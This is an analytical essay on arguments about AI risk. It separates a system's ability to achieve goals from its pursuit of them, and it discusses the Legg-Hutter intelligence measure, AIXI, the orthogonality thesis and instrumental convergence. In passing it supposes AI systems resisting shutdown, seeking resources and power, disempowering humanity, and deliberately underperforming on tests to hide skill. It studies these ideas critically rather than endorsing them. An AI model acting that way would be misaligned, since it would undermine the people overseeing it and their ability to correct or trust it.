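# Being able to achieve goals and having goals: two readings of intelligence in arguments about AI risk

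## What it means to be able to reach a goal and to pursue one

Under many definitions of intelligence, a system is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in a wide range of circumstances. This can be read in two ways. On the *ability reading*, it describes what a system would achieve if somebody gave it a goal. On the *pursuit reading*, it describes a system that has a goal and acts to reach it. People are often able to reach goals they don't pursue. For example, a locksmith may be able to open almost any door in town without trying to do so.

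Many arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence start with a system that is very good at achieving goals and predict that it will, for instance, gather resources or resist shutdown. This prediction depends on a *missing premise*, that the system has a goal of its own. A system's ability to achieve goals, however great, does not establish that premise.

### The basic terms, with a route planner

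A route planner like the one on most phones can show the fastest way to any address on its map, but it does nothing until somebody types one in.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a score. Its vocabulary fits this program well enough. The *agent* is the system that chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, here the driver, the car and the roads. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. The planner's policy is to show a route after a history that ends in a typed address and a blank screen after a history with no address. A *reward function* assigns a number to states or outcomes, and people use it to measure how well a policy does. For the planner, the reward could be −1 for every minute until the car arrives.

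In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent's task is to choose the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. With a reward of −1 per minute, the best policy is the one with the shortest expected journey.

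Each address needs its own version of that reward function, since arriving at the airport doesn't help someone who typed in the hospital. The overview also depicts an agent with a single policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. This is the formal counterpart of the planner, which takes a destination as input. A *given goal* is an objective that someone supplies from outside for one task, by a prompt, command or reward signal. A *standing goal* keeps guiding a system across tasks and when no one has set a task. The planner can take given goals, but for most of the day it has none.

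A reward function on its own is a way of scoring performance. A motoring magazine could score ten route planners by minutes of driving, and none of them would need to contain any trace of the score. Textbook usage can hide this. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That wording is harmless for an engineer who needs a name for what the number measures.

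### Ability and its "if" clause

The best-known philosophical account of ability is the *conditional analysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) formulates it this way: a person S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A. David Hume gave a similar account in 1748, when he described liberty as the power to move if we choose to move and to stay at rest if we choose that. The analysis gets most everyday cases right. For example, it implies that you can lift a cup, since you would lift it if you tried, but not a bus.

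In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised a classic objection to the conditional analysis of ability. Someone offers a man a bowl of candy with small red sugar balls in it, and he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so on the conditional analysis he is able to. But he cannot bring himself to choose, so he is unable to take one. A psychological obstacle can remove an ability just as a locked door can, but the conditional analysis leaves out obstacles to choosing because it covers only what would happen if the person chose to act.

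Lehrer's case is a serious problem for the analysis as an account of the ordinary word "can". It also shows that the truth of the conditional is no evidence that anybody is trying, because the conditional is true of a man who never tries to take the candy and never could try. Similarly, suppose a bug stops the planner's keyboard from accepting any address in one district of the city. The program would find the route to each of those addresses if it received them, though it never receives them. People might argue over whether the planner "can" direct drivers there, but it is certainly not trying to.

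Another objection concerns luck. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, yet she surely has the ability to make putts like that. Such cases are a reason to define ability by success rate. The philosopher Romy Jaster argued in 2020 that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This is much closer to how engineers test machines, over many trials, but it is still conditional because it counts only situations in which the person has the intention. A golfer who would sink 95 putts in 100 has the same success rate whether she plays every day or has given up the game.

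(Strictly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reserves "ability" for agents and speaks of mere things as having dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A reader who doubts that a route planner is an agent can substitute "disposition" throughout. A glass can be fragile and never break, so the gap is the same.)

### What pursuit adds

On the most widely held theory, wanting something is also a disposition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. Her ability to make tea and her desire for it are then both facts about what she would do, but under different conditions. She is able to make tea if she would end up with some when she tried, and she wants tea if, roughly, she would try given a kettle and five free minutes. So someone can be excellent at making tea and still loathe it.

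Trying also has a recognisable pattern from the outside. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, work with two marks of it from the philosophy of biology:

- *Persistence* is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. A student on her way to class stops to greet a friend and then carries on to the lecture hall.
- *Plasticity* is the tendency to find a way to the goal from many starting points. A homing torpedo reaches the ship whether the crew fires it from the south or the west.

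They measured persistence by how much more likely a thing is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance. They measured plasticity by how much longer its path gets as it starts farther from the goal, compared with a straight path. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. Both properties came in degrees and seemed partly independent of each other.

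Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a thing counts as goal-directed, and they have good reason to be cautious, since no definition has won general agreement. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every push, from any side, but hardly anyone would say it is pursuing a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation, but his account cannot handle people who pursue impossible goals. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also require the system to initiate the action in relation to the goal, and then to stop, carry on or give up in a way that is sensitive to that goal.

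A planner that shows one route and then goes blank has very little persistence or plasticity. A planner with live guidance has more, because it works out a new route when the driver misses a turning or a road closes. For the length of the trip, its guidance is persistent and plastic with respect to the address, so it seems fair to say that this planner pursues a given goal, in a thin sense. But it has no standing goal, because the driver starts the episode and can end it by pressing "cancel", after which the program no longer routes towards the address.

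Researchers call a system's pursuit of goals *goal-directedness*, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by whether a system uses the capabilities it has towards a goal. That definition is the useful one here because it doesn't count a system as less goal-directed merely for being less capable.

### Whose goal it is

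A system can succeed at a task because of the goals of whoever built it. Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes on AI safety, distinguishes the objectives an agent has been designed or selected to do well at from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. Insects such as ants contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they don't need any concept of the colony. An artificial agent might likewise trade stocks very well, and gain considerable power by doing so, without understanding how its trades affect society. The makers of a route planner selected its code for short journeys, and perhaps also for advertising revenue, but the program doesn't have to represent either as a goal.

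This means we can't establish the missing premise by arguing that "people built it to do X, so X is its goal". But if the designers' objective and the system's own goal are different things, a system could also end up with a goal that nobody intended.

Ngo's distinction assumes that there is some fact about which goals are the agent's own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of how to tell which goals those are. His main example is a chess-playing computer. An engineer could predict its moves from its physics (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but for a good chess program both methods are too laborious to be practical. Its opponent does better to take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer has the goal of checkmate and working out its most rational move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) held that a thing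 is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

Behaving as if it had a goal seems far too weak a test of whether something has one, since a lectern behaves exactly like something that wants above all to stay where it is. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replied that describing the lectern this way gives nobody any predictive power, because we already knew it would do nothing and made up the desire to match. He added that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

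Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, applied Dennett's idea to the definition of intelligence. AI pioneer John McCarthy had defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Sutton wanted to know what it means for something to have a goal. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarizes his answer as follows: a goal-seeking system is one that people can more usefully understand by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. Whether a thermostat fits this definition depends on who is trying to understand it. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of it as keeping the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does best to think about its parts.

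Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". Mathematically, if the reward function is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. A further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

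If the standard for having a goal is so lax that a broken thermostat meets it, the missing premise is easy to establish, but nothing alarming follows from it. If the standard is strict enough that having a goal would tell us something about a system's conduct, the argument needs evidence that the system meets it. An argument about risk that uses the lax standard for its premise and the strict one for its conclusion is invalid, because it changes what "having a goal" means. Dennett's test does at least give a sensible result for the idle route planner. The hypothesis that it wants to get people to places predicts nothing beyond what we would expect if it simply waits for an address, and if taken seriously it predicts activity that never happens.

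### The inference written out

With these terms in hand, the disputed step looks like this.

The **ability claim** is that, for every goal G, if somebody gives the system G, the system achieves G. The **pursuit claim** is that there is a goal G that the system pursues.

The ability claim does not entail the pursuit claim. For example, if the goals are addresses on a map, the ability claim is true of an idle route planner, but the pursuit claim is false. The ability claim is a conditional, so it can be true even if its "if" clause is never satisfied.

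Being able to reach goals also does not imply having any particular goal. If a planner can find the airport as easily as the hospital, that ability gives us no reason to think it favours either. Even if we learned from some other source that a system had a goal, we could not infer which one from its general competence. Pursuing a goal does not imply being able to reach it, either. People have pursued the Holy Grail, and a mouse can search a maze for cheese when there is none to find.

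A second planner could have the same map and search method, plus a routine that tries to increase the number of trips people take whenever the planner is idle. It sends people notifications, changes its messages when they stop responding, and starts again the next day. Both planners find the way to every address equally well, so the ability claim is true of both, but the pursuit claim is true only of the second. Something beyond this ability must therefore make the pursuit claim true.

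An added premise can state that fact. The weakest candidate is that somebody has typed an address. If the navigation system gives live guidance, it then pursues the goal it was given until the car arrives or the driver cancels. This premise is too weak for an argument about what a system will do unasked, because such an argument needs a standing goal. Adding "the system has a standing goal and acts on it" would make the inference valid, but only because the new premise contains the conclusion.

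The interesting way to repair the argument is to add a generalisation, such as "systems that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, and that people build by the methods they actually use, end up with standing goals". Together with the ability claim and the fact that people built the system by those methods, this implies the pursuit claim. If the generalisation is true of most such systems but not all, the pursuit claim is only probable, but a probable catastrophe is enough to worry about. The generalisation is an empirical claim about engineers, training methods and customers, so it needs its own evidence.

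The way a system gets its goal may matter a good deal. Typing an address into a route planner gives it a goal without changing its code. A reward signal during training gives a system a goal by changing its policy, and the changed policy may keep something of that goal after the signal stops.

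## How the Legg-Hutter measure scores an agent

The *universal intelligence measure* is the best-known attempt to quantify the ability to achieve goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, had in common. In all ten, an individual deals with surroundings it doesn't fully know, with varying success. Success implies a goal, but the definitions don't specify one, and people's goals vary. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

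### How a goal gets into the test

An agent must be given a task before it can be scored. Legg and Hutter wrote that an agent with no objective, or one with no desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings, could perhaps be intelligent in an abstract sense. They set both cases aside because that intelligence would be unobservable and, "more importantly, of no practical consequence". They were interested in the kind of intelligence that comes into effect when an agent has an objective and actively pursues it.

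Legg and Hutter therefore accepted that an agent can be able to achieve goals without pursuing them, but limited their measure to agents that do both. This is a sensible way to design a test, though "no practical consequence" seems too strong. A route planner's map and search method do nothing while it is idle, but they matter to the driver who later enters an address. Because Legg and Hutter assumed from the outset that the agents they measure pursue goals, nobody can cite a high score as evidence that capable agents have goals.

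In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) adapted the measure to computer games. They made the same assumption, "for practicality", that every environment produces a numerical reward and that the agent's goal is to maximise it. They did not rule out that intelligence might be partly "contemplative", but they could not conceive of how to measure it in an agent with no goal-driven behaviour.

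Legg and Hutter had arrived at the reward by ruling out two other ways to give an agent a goal. The designer could build a goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. The tester could explain the goal in words, but in 2007 that seemed too much to assume of a machine, and it doesn't work well even on a dog or a cat. Treats do work on a dog, so they gave the agent something similar, an extra input with a number that indicates how good its current situation is. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is fixed, since it is always to collect as much reward as possible. In a broad sense it is flexible, because the reward can depend on anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Similarly, a dog may always want treats but have to roll over for them one day and fetch a ball the next.

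The broad goal is a given goal, set by whoever wrote the environment. The narrow goal would be a standing goal if the agent really had it, because it would carry over from one task to the next. But Legg and Hutter stipulated that the agent has the narrow goal and did not test whether it does.

In an earlier report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) also had some trouble deciding where reward belongs. They pointed out that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people this interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. That suggests putting reward inside the agent, but an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which would make the test meaningless. They thought the most accurate arrangement would be a separate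 goal system between the agent and the world. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment, so the formula has no term for any goal of the agent's own.

### The formula

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and this repeats, producing a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$ of observations, rewards and actions. The agent is a policy $\pi$, and the environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation and reward after each history. Anything could be inside the agent, including a clever algorithm, an enormous look-up table or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

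The value of the agent in one environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there:

$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right] \le 1$$

Without some restriction, this sum could be infinite, so Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, but this limits how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that multiplies rewards by 0.95 for each further step plans only about 20 steps ahead, and whatever the discount rate, some tasks require planning further.

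Legg and Hutter then had to combine results from infinitely many environments into one score. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so they gave simpler ones more. The complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually has no short program. The weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves it, and an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

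Legg and Hutter weighted simple environments more heavily because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Under this weighting, agents that bet on simple patterns do better on average.

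The universal intelligence of the agent is the weighted sum over the set $E$ of all computable environments that respect the limit on reward:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

(Turner and colleagues' POWER, by contrast, averages over reward functions instead of environments.)

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low by this formula because it could play only chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring reward scores higher. Looking ahead also raises an agent's score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. Over two steps, climbing brings more than five times as much reward as resting, but a program that considers only the next reward chooses it only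 by accident.

In practice, the score reflects a narrower range of environments than "wide range of environments" suggests. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the rest almost completely determine the score.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by generating random programs in a tiny programming language and using each as an environment. They used 10,000 samples per test for most agents. An agent that acted at random scored zero. Several standard learning algorithms ranked in the order experts would expect, and an approximation of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scored highest in the longest trials. The ranking is some evidence that the measure behaves sensibly. But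 apart from the random agent, every agent tested was a reinforcement learning algorithm written to seek reward, so the experiment included no capable agent that didn't seek it.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrated their framework with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. If the guess is correct, the player keeps both coins, a reward of $1, and otherwise gets nothing. The game then repeats with two new coins.

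With fair coins, the chance of no heads is 1/4, of one head 1/2 and of two heads 1/4. A player who always guesses one head earns 0.5 a round on average, and a player who always guesses no heads earns 0.25. A player who picks among the three guesses at random earns the average of the three chances, 1/3. To keep the total within 1, the first round could pay at most 0.5 and the second 0.25, halving each round after that. The three players' values $V$ are then also 0.5, 0.25 and 1/3.

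Suppose a small child guesses at random with no idea of the odds. A statistician who knows the odds also guesses at random, because she finds the money trivial and is just passing the time. They have the same policy, so they have the same value, 1/3. If someone offered the statistician a thousand dollars for each correct guess, she would presumably earn the top score from the next round on, while the child would carry on as before. A statistician who always guessed "none", because she would rather the host kept the coins, would score lower than the child.

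A low score is therefore poor evidence of inability. On the ability reading, intelligence depends on what an agent would achieve if it took on a goal, but $V$ measures what the agent does achieve when offered a reward. The two agree only if the agent takes the reward as its goal. Legg and Hutter came close to this problem when they discussed tests on animals. A tester can't tell an animal what the task is, so a bad result might mean that the animal couldn't solve the task, never learned what the task was, or wasn't hungry. To tell the statistician from the child, a tester needs to measure separately what each can do, and some newer scores of goal-directedness make that correction.

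Schaul and colleagues saw that agents might also do badly on purpose. If a test measured intelligence by improvement between early and late trials, the agent best at hiding its skill at the start would score highest. Their design ignores rewards from a learning phase and lets the agent decide when the evaluation begins.

A high score is more informative, provided it comes from many environments. It means little in the Two Coins Game alone, since a broken machine that can only output "one" earns the maximum expected reward when the coins are fair. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and exactly one head in 18%. The broken machine then averages 0.18 per round, while a player who notices the bias and switches to "two" averages 0.81. An agent that does well with fair coins, biased coins and many other games is very probably using the rewards to learn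 which actions earn them.

This kind of responsiveness is what a high score shows. It doesn't show that the agent has a standing goal outside the test. The player who switched to "two" may go home and never think about coins again, or may spend the night planning to steal the host's supply, and the score would be the same. Even within the formula, some behaviour makes no difference. In an environment that always pays zero, an agent that sits still does as well as one that tries to take over everything in reach. (An agent can't always tell that it is in such an environment, so its habits there may affect its score in others that start the same way and pay later.)

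### Agents that avoid reward

Legg and Hutter remarked in passing that a random agent would have the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, worked out how agents that do try to perform badly score. They allowed rewards between −1 and 1, so that an environment can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image, identical except that each reward has the opposite sign. Every agent also has a mirror image, which treats punishments as the original treats rewards.

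They proved that if the reference machine assigns an environment and its mirror image the same complexity, the mirror-image agent's score is exactly the negative of the original agent's. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so its score equals its own negative and must be zero.

The Two Coins Game shows why the scores cancel. Let a correct guess pay +1 and a wrong guess −1, and let the mirrored game pay the reverse. These are the average rewards per round with fair coins, once the players in the last two rows have worked out which game they are in:

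| Player | Original game | Mirrored game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always guesses none | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Seeks reward | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Avoids reward | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With a symmetric reference machine, then, any score other than zero proves that the agent's actions depend on the rewards. The score may therefore have little to do with ability in the everyday sense. A route planner that finds the fastest way to every address on its map gets its goals from a keyboard and doesn't use a reward signal, so it scores zero, the same as a program that repeats one action forever. Most AI systems today get their goals in words, and their scores would depend on whether they try to increase the number in the reward channel.

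The reward-avoiding player in the table does not seem stupid, since avoiding reward so reliably takes as much skill as collecting it. Alexander and Hutter compared this player to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. They wrote that "if mathematical functions could have desires", one might give the agent the benefit of the doubt and assume that it wants punishment. The absolute value of $\Upsilon$ would then be the better measure of its intelligence. This would fit more closely with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Alexander and Hutter did not choose between the two versions. They regarded $\Upsilon$ as a measure of performance and its absolute value as a measure of the ability to push rewards consistently to either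 extreme.

But taking the absolute value helps only agents whose aim is the exact opposite of the tester's, so it doesn't solve the statistician's problem. A player who ignores the money and uses her guesses to encode a message still scores zero, no matter how ingenious the code is.

### AIXI, the top scorer

AIXI gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it calculates how probable each computable environment is, given the history so far and the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. It then considers every way the interaction could continue and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it requires $K$, which is uncomputable. Its top score doesn't independently confirm that the measure is right, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

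AIXI is able to obtain reward and also pursues it after every history, including those in which it has not yet received any. Any other agent with the maximum score must also choose its actions to maximise expected reward for as long as the interaction lasts. This might seem to show that future systems would pursue reward too if their scores came close enough to the maximum.

But an agent can score as close to the maximum as we like and then stop pursuing anything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. The agent in the proof follows a table of what AIXI would do after every possible history of up to $k$ steps, then repeats one fixed action forever. If $k$ is large enough, the rewards it misses are negligible. Nobody could build this agent, because its table would be absurdly large. But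 Legg and Hutter had explicitly accepted agents that run on gigantic look-up tables, so by their own standard it has almost perfect intelligence, even though it has no goal after the table ends.

AIXI gets the top score, but the score is a weighted average over environments, so AIXI need not be the best agent in any particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that starts with substantial knowledge about Earth would do better than AIXI here. For example, it would be unwise to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving software in environments that have nothing to do with roads.

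### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching to another machine changes each complexity by at most a constant, the length of the program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter knew that switching could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

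Leike and Hutter showed that if the choice of machine is unrestricted, it can reverse the ranking of agents. Suppose AIXI, built with one machine, first takes some action $a$. In one possible environment, $a$ leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On a second machine, the program for this environment can be so short that the environment gets nearly all the weight. Measured with that second machine, AIXI scores close to zero, while an agent that does anything else first scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine gives it a score almost as high as possible. They called the measure "entirely subjective".

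Another of their results shows the opposite case, pursuit without ability. They built a version of AIXI with a machine that makes the agent almost certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will lead to zero reward forever. The agent follows the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. It maximises expected reward as single-mindedly as any other AIXI, but if the policy is bad, it scores close to the minimum on the original machine.

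These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter said that we should consider them unnatural, but they knew of no successful attempt to define what makes a machine natural. Alexander and Hutter offered their symmetry condition as part of an answer. It rules out the worst case for interpreting high scores, because an agent that does nothing ignores rewards and so scores exactly zero on a symmetric machine. The condition still leaves a wide choice of machines. Alexander and Hutter noted that one could measure chess intelligence by picking a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program.

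Legg and Veness found, more encouragingly, that small changes to their machine left the ranking of agents much the same in practice. They admitted that this was only one data point. In an argument about risk, such a score means little unless the reader knows which environments carry the most weight.

### Whose goals the definitions mention

Other definitions of intelligence in terms of goals closely resemble Legg and Hutter's but differ on whose goals count. Legg and Hutter collected several, including definitions by McCarthy, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, David Poole and James Albus, and the psychologist Robert Sternberg. Two more recur in writing on AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives one in *If We Succeed* (2022), as the notion of intelligence that prevailed in the early decades of AI. Luke Muehlhauser gives the other in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter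 of an online book about the prospect of superhuman AI.

| Definition | Key words | Whose goals |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | "ability to achieve goals in the world" | Unspecified |
| Goertzel | "Achieving complex goals in complex environments" | Unspecified |
| Legg and Hutter | "ability to achieve goals" | Unspecified in words; supplied by the environment in the formula |
| Poole | "its goal", with flexibility to "changing goals" | The agent's, but open to change |
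| Russell | "its objectives" | The machine's, once people have defined them |
| Muehlhauser | "ability to optimize for its goals" | The agent's |
| Albus | "the system's ultimate goal" | The system's |
| Sternberg | "whatever it is you want to attain" | The person's |

McCarthy's wording fits the ability reading best, because it refers to an ability, whether or not anyone is using it. Goertzel dropped the word "ability". Taken literally, his phrase covers only systems that are currently achieving something, so a chess program would not count as intelligent between games. He almost certainly didn't mean that, and his phrase is probably shorthand for McCarthy's idea. Albus, at the other end of the table, defined success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal, so his definition applies only to systems that have an ultimate goal.

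Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve "its objectives". Here "its" indicates which objectives the machine is working towards and leaves open where they came from, since Russell adds in the next sentence that "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". His definition is the easiest to misread because "its objectives" sounds like the pursuit reading. His argument about risk likewise concerns fixed objectives that people have put into machines and specified badly. He says that there is no need to imagine a machine that spontaneously generates objectives of its own.

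Russell therefore doesn't infer goals from intelligence. He gets the missing premise from a claim about engineering, that nearly all developers build systems to optimise an objective that someone fixes in advance. This is the right kind of premise because it is about how people make the machines. Whether it gives a machine a standing goal depends on how long the objective stays in place. One of Russell's examples of the standard approach is route-finding for satellite navigation, where the destination changes with every trip.

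The meaning of intelligence shifts partway through Muehlhauser's chapter. He starts from Legg and Hutter's sentence and raises a good objection to it. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would be much better able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but hardly anyone would say he had become more intelligent. He therefore divides by the resources used, and defines intelligence as an agent's ability to optimise "for its goals" relative to those resources. The objection justifies dividing by resources, but not adding the word "its". The addition is probably just ordinary English, since the people whose intelligence we usually discuss do have goals. But it turns a definition about ability into one that presupposes an agent with goals of its own, without any argument for the change.

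Some measures make that presupposition explicit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes taking the agent's own ranking of possible outcomes and counting how many rank at least as high as the one that happened. If only 3 outcomes in 3,000 do, the agent has achieved an outcome in the top thousandth of its ranking. This measure is fairer to the statistician. If she would rather the host kept the coins, always guessing none serves her preference better than always guessing one, and the tester can credit her for it. But the tester has to know her preferences before scoring her. The method can't establish that a system has preferences, because some ranking would fit even the broken thermostat.

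## What the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses each assume

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the two theses behind the best-known argument that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. The *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any *final goal*, a goal that it seeks for its own sake. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same *instrumental goals*, such as survival and resources, as means to their final goals. Both theses concern agents that already have final goals, so neither establishes that a capable system has one.

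### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can use this skill "in the service of any goal". In his examples, a superintelligent AI's only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent that wanted paperclips would work out that they don't matter much and come to want something better. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his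 future suffering unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is all that "intelligence" means here.

Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He allows for a few gaps. For example, a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Every other point has a position on both axes, so every point is already an agent with a final goal. The graph has no place for a capable system without one. (Such a system wouldn't sit at zero on the goal axis, because goals don't come in amounts. Counting sand is neither more nor less of a goal than calculating pi.)

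In symbols, let $I(x)$ be the intelligence of a system $x$ and $G(x)$ its final goal, and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is possible that". The orthogonality thesis is then:

$$\text{for nearly all } i \text{ and } g:\quad \Diamond\,\exists x\,\big(I(x)=i \,\wedge\, G(x)=g\big)$$

The missing premise has a different form. It is that nearly every system people build above some level of intelligence $i^*$ has some final goal or other:

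$$\text{for nearly all } x:\quad I(x)\ge i^* \;\rightarrow\; \exists g\,\big(G(x)=g\big)$$

A person of any height could support any football team, but it doesn't follow that every tall person supports one.

The goal axis could naturally include "no final goal" as another option. If intelligence constrains an agent's choice of goal so little, it is hard to see why it would rule out having none. But like Bostrom's thesis, this would only be a claim about what is possible. Bostrom points out in a footnote that his thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Similarly, a superintelligence without a goal might be possible even if nobody ever builds one.

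Bostrom also notes that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, which would take processing power and perhaps intelligence. So an agent may need intelligence to have complicated goals. The missing premise is the converse, that a sufficiently intelligent system will have a goal.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom names five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping those goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, more energy would help both a system that makes paperclips and one that calculates pi, and both would stop working towards their goals if someone switched them off. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things and adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that they would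 help.

His argument that an agent has reason to survive assumes that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". If the agent still exists next year, it can act then to promote that goal. The argument applies to the route planner that tries to increase the number of trips people take and starts again each morning, because it can't send notifications after someone deletes it. It doesn't apply to a planner whose only goal is to get one driver to the airport by noon, because existing next week wouldn't help achieve that goal.

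Circumstances also matter, and even intelligence isn't always worth keeping. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Realization could be true even if Goal Pursuit is false. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A catastrophe would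 require more than Goal Pursuit, since agents would have to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and very few people want that much power.

Thorstad also notes, without pursuing the point, that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume we can accurately model artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a difficulty about Goal Realization itself. The argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and the paper contends that neither of two leading accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports a dangerous form of convergence.

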